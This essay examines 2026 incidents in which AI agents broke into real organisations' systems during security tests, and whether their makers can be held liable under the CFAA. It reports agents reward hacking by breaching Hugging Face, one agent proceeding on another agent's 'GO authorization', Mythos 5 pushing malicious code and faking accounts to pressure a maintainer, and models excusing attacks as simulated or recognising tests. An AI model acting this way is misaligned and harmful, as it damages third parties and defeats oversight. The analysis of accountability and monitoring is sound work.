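The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

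OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also breached an Australian government health website, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Meta and Google have disclosed break-ins too. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026).

### Reward hacking

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the agent had resorted to cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said breaking into another firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

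Woodward is right that we don't need to suppose the agents had acquired a sinister goal of their own. But they did what they were asked only in a very narrow sense, like a pupil who is told to get full marks and steals the exam paper.

OpenAI calls this behaviour reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher score or makes the score easier to get. Schneier's 2021 essay *When AIs Start Hacking* treats it as one case of a much older practice, hacking, by which he means exploiting loopholes in any system, whether a computer or a tax code. He says an AI hacks when it reaches its goal in a way that its designers "neither wanted nor intended". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things learned to drive backwards instead, because it had no bump sensors at the back.

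This is hacking in the exploratory sense, but the explorer is not human. The machine does something its makers did not plan, and calling it hacking implies no malice. Peter Samson, who defined a hack in 1959 and later explained it as an unorthodox use of technology, might have enjoyed the vacuum cleaner example. But much of the moral case for exploring rested on what the explorer learned, and the agents in July were trying to earn a score.

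The term also describes why OpenAI's agents broke in, but not what they did to Hugging Face. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to read tomorrow's exam has committed a break-in as well as cheated. The agents likewise hacked in both senses, while the vacuum cleaner hacked only its own training.

Schneier expected an AI to cheat without realising it. He compared this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. He argued that the engineers knew they were cheating, but an AI might find the same trick without any "conception of the box" it was thinking outside.

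OpenAI's records do not fit this prediction well. While the agents were attacking Hugging Face, one of them wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," and noted that the attack might still lead to the solution. Other agents came across the same plan and refused to join. One wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." The models could evidently describe the attack correctly, but doing so did not reliably stop them.

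### What would it mean for a model to intend something?

An intruder can intend to get in without malice, as the porter did when he opened the actor's record to save his life. So the break-in at Hugging Face could have been intentional even though OpenAI's agents bore the company no malice.

The agents intended the break-in, in a modest sense of the word. They divided the work, kept trying when something failed, and waited for one another before acting. An observer could have better predicted what they would do next by assuming that they were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems and wanted the answers to the test.

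In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) give two traditional conditions for moral responsibility: the agent must act freely, and it must understand its intentions and their consequences. They think agents that choose their own targets raise the question of whether a model could act freely, but they leave that question open.

A model's written reasoning is hard to interpret, though it is the most obvious evidence of what the model understood. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and went ahead. Only Hugging Face could authorise anyone to use its computers, so a human contractor who accepted a colleague's permission would be either confused or glad of an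 excuse. It is unclear whether either description fits a model. Happe and colleagues warn that language models may invent their reasons after they have acted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way to examine such reasons experimentally. In July it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left access to the real internet on, as it normally did then, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment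 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

In its reasoning, the model often described the people it was attacking as part of the simulation. A person who sincerely believed that would have a good defence, since someone playing a shooting game does not intend to hurt anybody. To check whether this belief explained the attacks, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers judged its arguments that the people were simulated to be invalid, and found similar results in models from other companies.

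If a belief is the reason for an act, changing the belief should change the act. On this evidence, "they are only simulated" looks more like an excuse than a reason. But the model may have taken the statement that its target was real as part of the test, and in the replays it would have been correct, because there was no real maintainer to attack. UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much better they would behave outside a test.

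The administrators Spafford wrote about had a similar problem in 1990, when every intruder they caught could claim to be just looking. Researchers can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, as many times as they like, to find out what caused it, which nobody could do with Robert Morris's. The results are better evidence than any of the model's statements about itself. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

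The excuse is much better in Anthropic's four earlier cases, because Claude's instructions did describe a simulation. If those instructions misled Claude, the people who wrote them and left the connection open are mainly responsible.

### A confession with the names changed

The legal dispute is about the companies, since nobody has proposed putting a model on trial. At a Senate hearing in the autumn, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the Hugging Face incident. The result, he said, would read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him and several lawyers who are less sure.

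Ohm's point is strong as a matter of fairness, because Hugging Face had the same trouble whoever got in. But it doesn't establish guilt, because replacing the AI agent with an employee assumes the intent that prosecutors would find hardest to prove. An employee is a person with intentions, and American courts often attribute what employees do in their jobs to the company. They have no such rule for software. In its August ruling on Amazon and Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit decided that the CFAA's wording does not treat an AI agent as a person, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

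The ruling narrows the search for a defendant. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick reads it to mean that some person must be doing the accessing, and that the challenge is to work out which person. In Amazon's case, it was the shopper. In OpenAI's test, the only candidate is OpenAI, which built the model, set the task and ran the model on its own machines. But the court expressly limited its decision to Amazon's case, and even if OpenAI did the accessing, prosecutors would have to show that it did so intentionally.

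Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". This is because the department's manual requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, as saying that even an agent's intentional act would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

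### Testing the recklessness argument

Cohen and colleagues at Ballard Spahr think a prosecutor could overcome this by arguing recklessness. OpenAI took a very capable model, tasked it with exploiting software, weakened its safeguards and left it with a restricted link to the outside world. Woodward also thought letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

The description may well be fair, but the offence they have in mind, section 1030(a)(5)(B), also requires intentional access without authorisation. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had been reckless would still have to prove that it meant to get into a computer it had no right to use.

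Their two precedents have the same limitation, because both defendants meant their code to enter other people's machines. Morris was wrong about what his worm would do there. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a civil case from 2021, the carmaker sent its customers' cars a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage. OpenAI's position is closer to what Morris's would have been if he had built his worm for a sealed laboratory and found out a week later that it had escaped.

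Proving damage could also be difficult, since copying a file does not count as damage. Running commands on dozens of servers might count, but the known harm to Hugging Face was mostly stolen credentials, copied data and the cost of the investigation. Masnick thinks the lack of real damage, compared with the Morris worm, makes charges less likely.

The Act's other access and damage offences each require intentional access or intentional damage, and nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to damage anything. As the law stands, a company seems to be outside the CFAA however carelessly it lets an agent loose.

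### Does repetition make it knowing?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its models might do. After a second, third or fourth case, he argued, the conduct is at least knowing.

The argument depends on who knew what at the time, and the incidents did not become public in the order they happened. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that outside researchers later found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May.

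| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, fourth case | January 2026 | September |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki and RubyGems | May | After outside researchers found it |
| Gemini, three companies | May | September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Detected 28 July | 4 August |

Most of these break-ins came before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so the companies could not have learned from it, though by September they seemed to have let the same thing happen repeatedly after due warning. The exception is the AISI incident, which came to light a week after the announcement, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Kajunju's argument will be much stronger against anyone whose agent breaks in during 2027.

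However, OpenAI had private warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting unauthorized internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. The company wrote in its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary that they "should have".

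*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, says that a crime is hard to prove when an agent does something its operator could not have anticipated, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls might change that. Courts can also treat wilful blindness (consciously avoiding the facts) as knowledge. By OpenAI's account, the right people did not hear about the warnings, which is different from consciously avoiding them.

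Even full knowledge of the danger would not amount to intent. A bus company knows that some of its drivers will speed, but it doesn't intend them to. If it does nothing about the speeding, we would naturally call it reckless, which returns us to the gap in section 1030(a)(5)(B).

### Charges, suits and bills

Nobody had filed criminal charges by mid-October, according to Mills, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the companies created a model with that intention. In June, before the incidents became public, President Trump had ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order did not change what counts as a crime.

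In a negligence lawsuit, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to break in. A civil claim under the CFAA would still require proof of intent, because the victim has to prove a violation of the Act. Alston & Bird note that California now generally stops a company from escaping civil liability solely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

Hugging Face would have had a good deal of evidence against OpenAI. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on this test, and it says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and controls in its public products can reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In OpenAI's defence, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such tests were "totally normal". OpenAI had checked the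 test environment beforehand, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. It also had a good reason to weaken the safeguards, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. That reason does not justify leaving the monitors off, because monitoring a model does not stop it from trying.

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, *Media Monitor* reports. The decision leaves the courts no obvious chance to rule on how careful a company has to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that AI companies should be liable for what they build, and he opposes exempting them.

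Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. The bill's effect would depend heavily on its wording. A rule that made operators guilty whenever an agent went somewhere it wasn't allowed could apply to a shopper whose agent opened the wrong page. A narrower rule could punish an operator who knew of a serious risk that the agent would break in and ran it anyway, a case the current Act leaves out. Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

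### What the people who run agents owe

Happe and colleagues compare a person who runs a penetration-testing agent to an employer who delegates a job. That person remains responsible for what they could have foreseen, and cannot pass all of that responsibility on to the company that made the model or the people who built the tool. If intent determined blame instead, nobody would be to blame for the Hugging Face break-in, except perhaps the agents.

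Happe and colleagues also discuss a stricter view from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default holds everyone who helped cause a bad outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended. They test it on a toolmaker who builds a testing agent with the best safeguards available. A user later swaps in a stronger model, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. They doubt that the toolmaker deserves blame, although he helped cause the harm. This seems right, and it shows why foreseeability matters. OpenAI has a weaker defence than the toolmaker, because it made the model, ran it and had seen signs of trouble in May.

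Their main demand is that a human oversee an agent whenever it works outside a contained test environment. They also want toolmakers to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and to publish a safety review stating which actions the tool will refuse and which it cannot prevent. Anyone who uses an agent to find a flaw has the same duty to report it responsibly as someone who finds it by hand. They admit that human oversight prevents only accidents, because a criminal will approve the attack.

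OpenAI could have accepted all this and still run its test without monitoring it, because it believed the environment was contained. A better rule would assume that containment may fail. AISI drew roughly this lesson from its own incident, and says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A person could not practically approve every step either. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days, an average of at least one every ten seconds. A person could approve only the important ones, such as an agent's first contact with a computer outside the test, and would have to leave the rest to automatic monitoring.

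Lawyers give companies similar advice with litigation in mind. Alston & Bird recommend limiting what each agent can reach and rehearsing what to do if one gets out. Cohen and colleagues advise recording the reasons for every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented analysis of the risks can help to defeat a charge of recklessness. But that document can also support the charge if the company then did little about the risks, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk and the document is strong evidence of it.

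When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alarm, OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause the agent's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average speed of the July intrusion, the agents could take nearly 180 more actions in that time.
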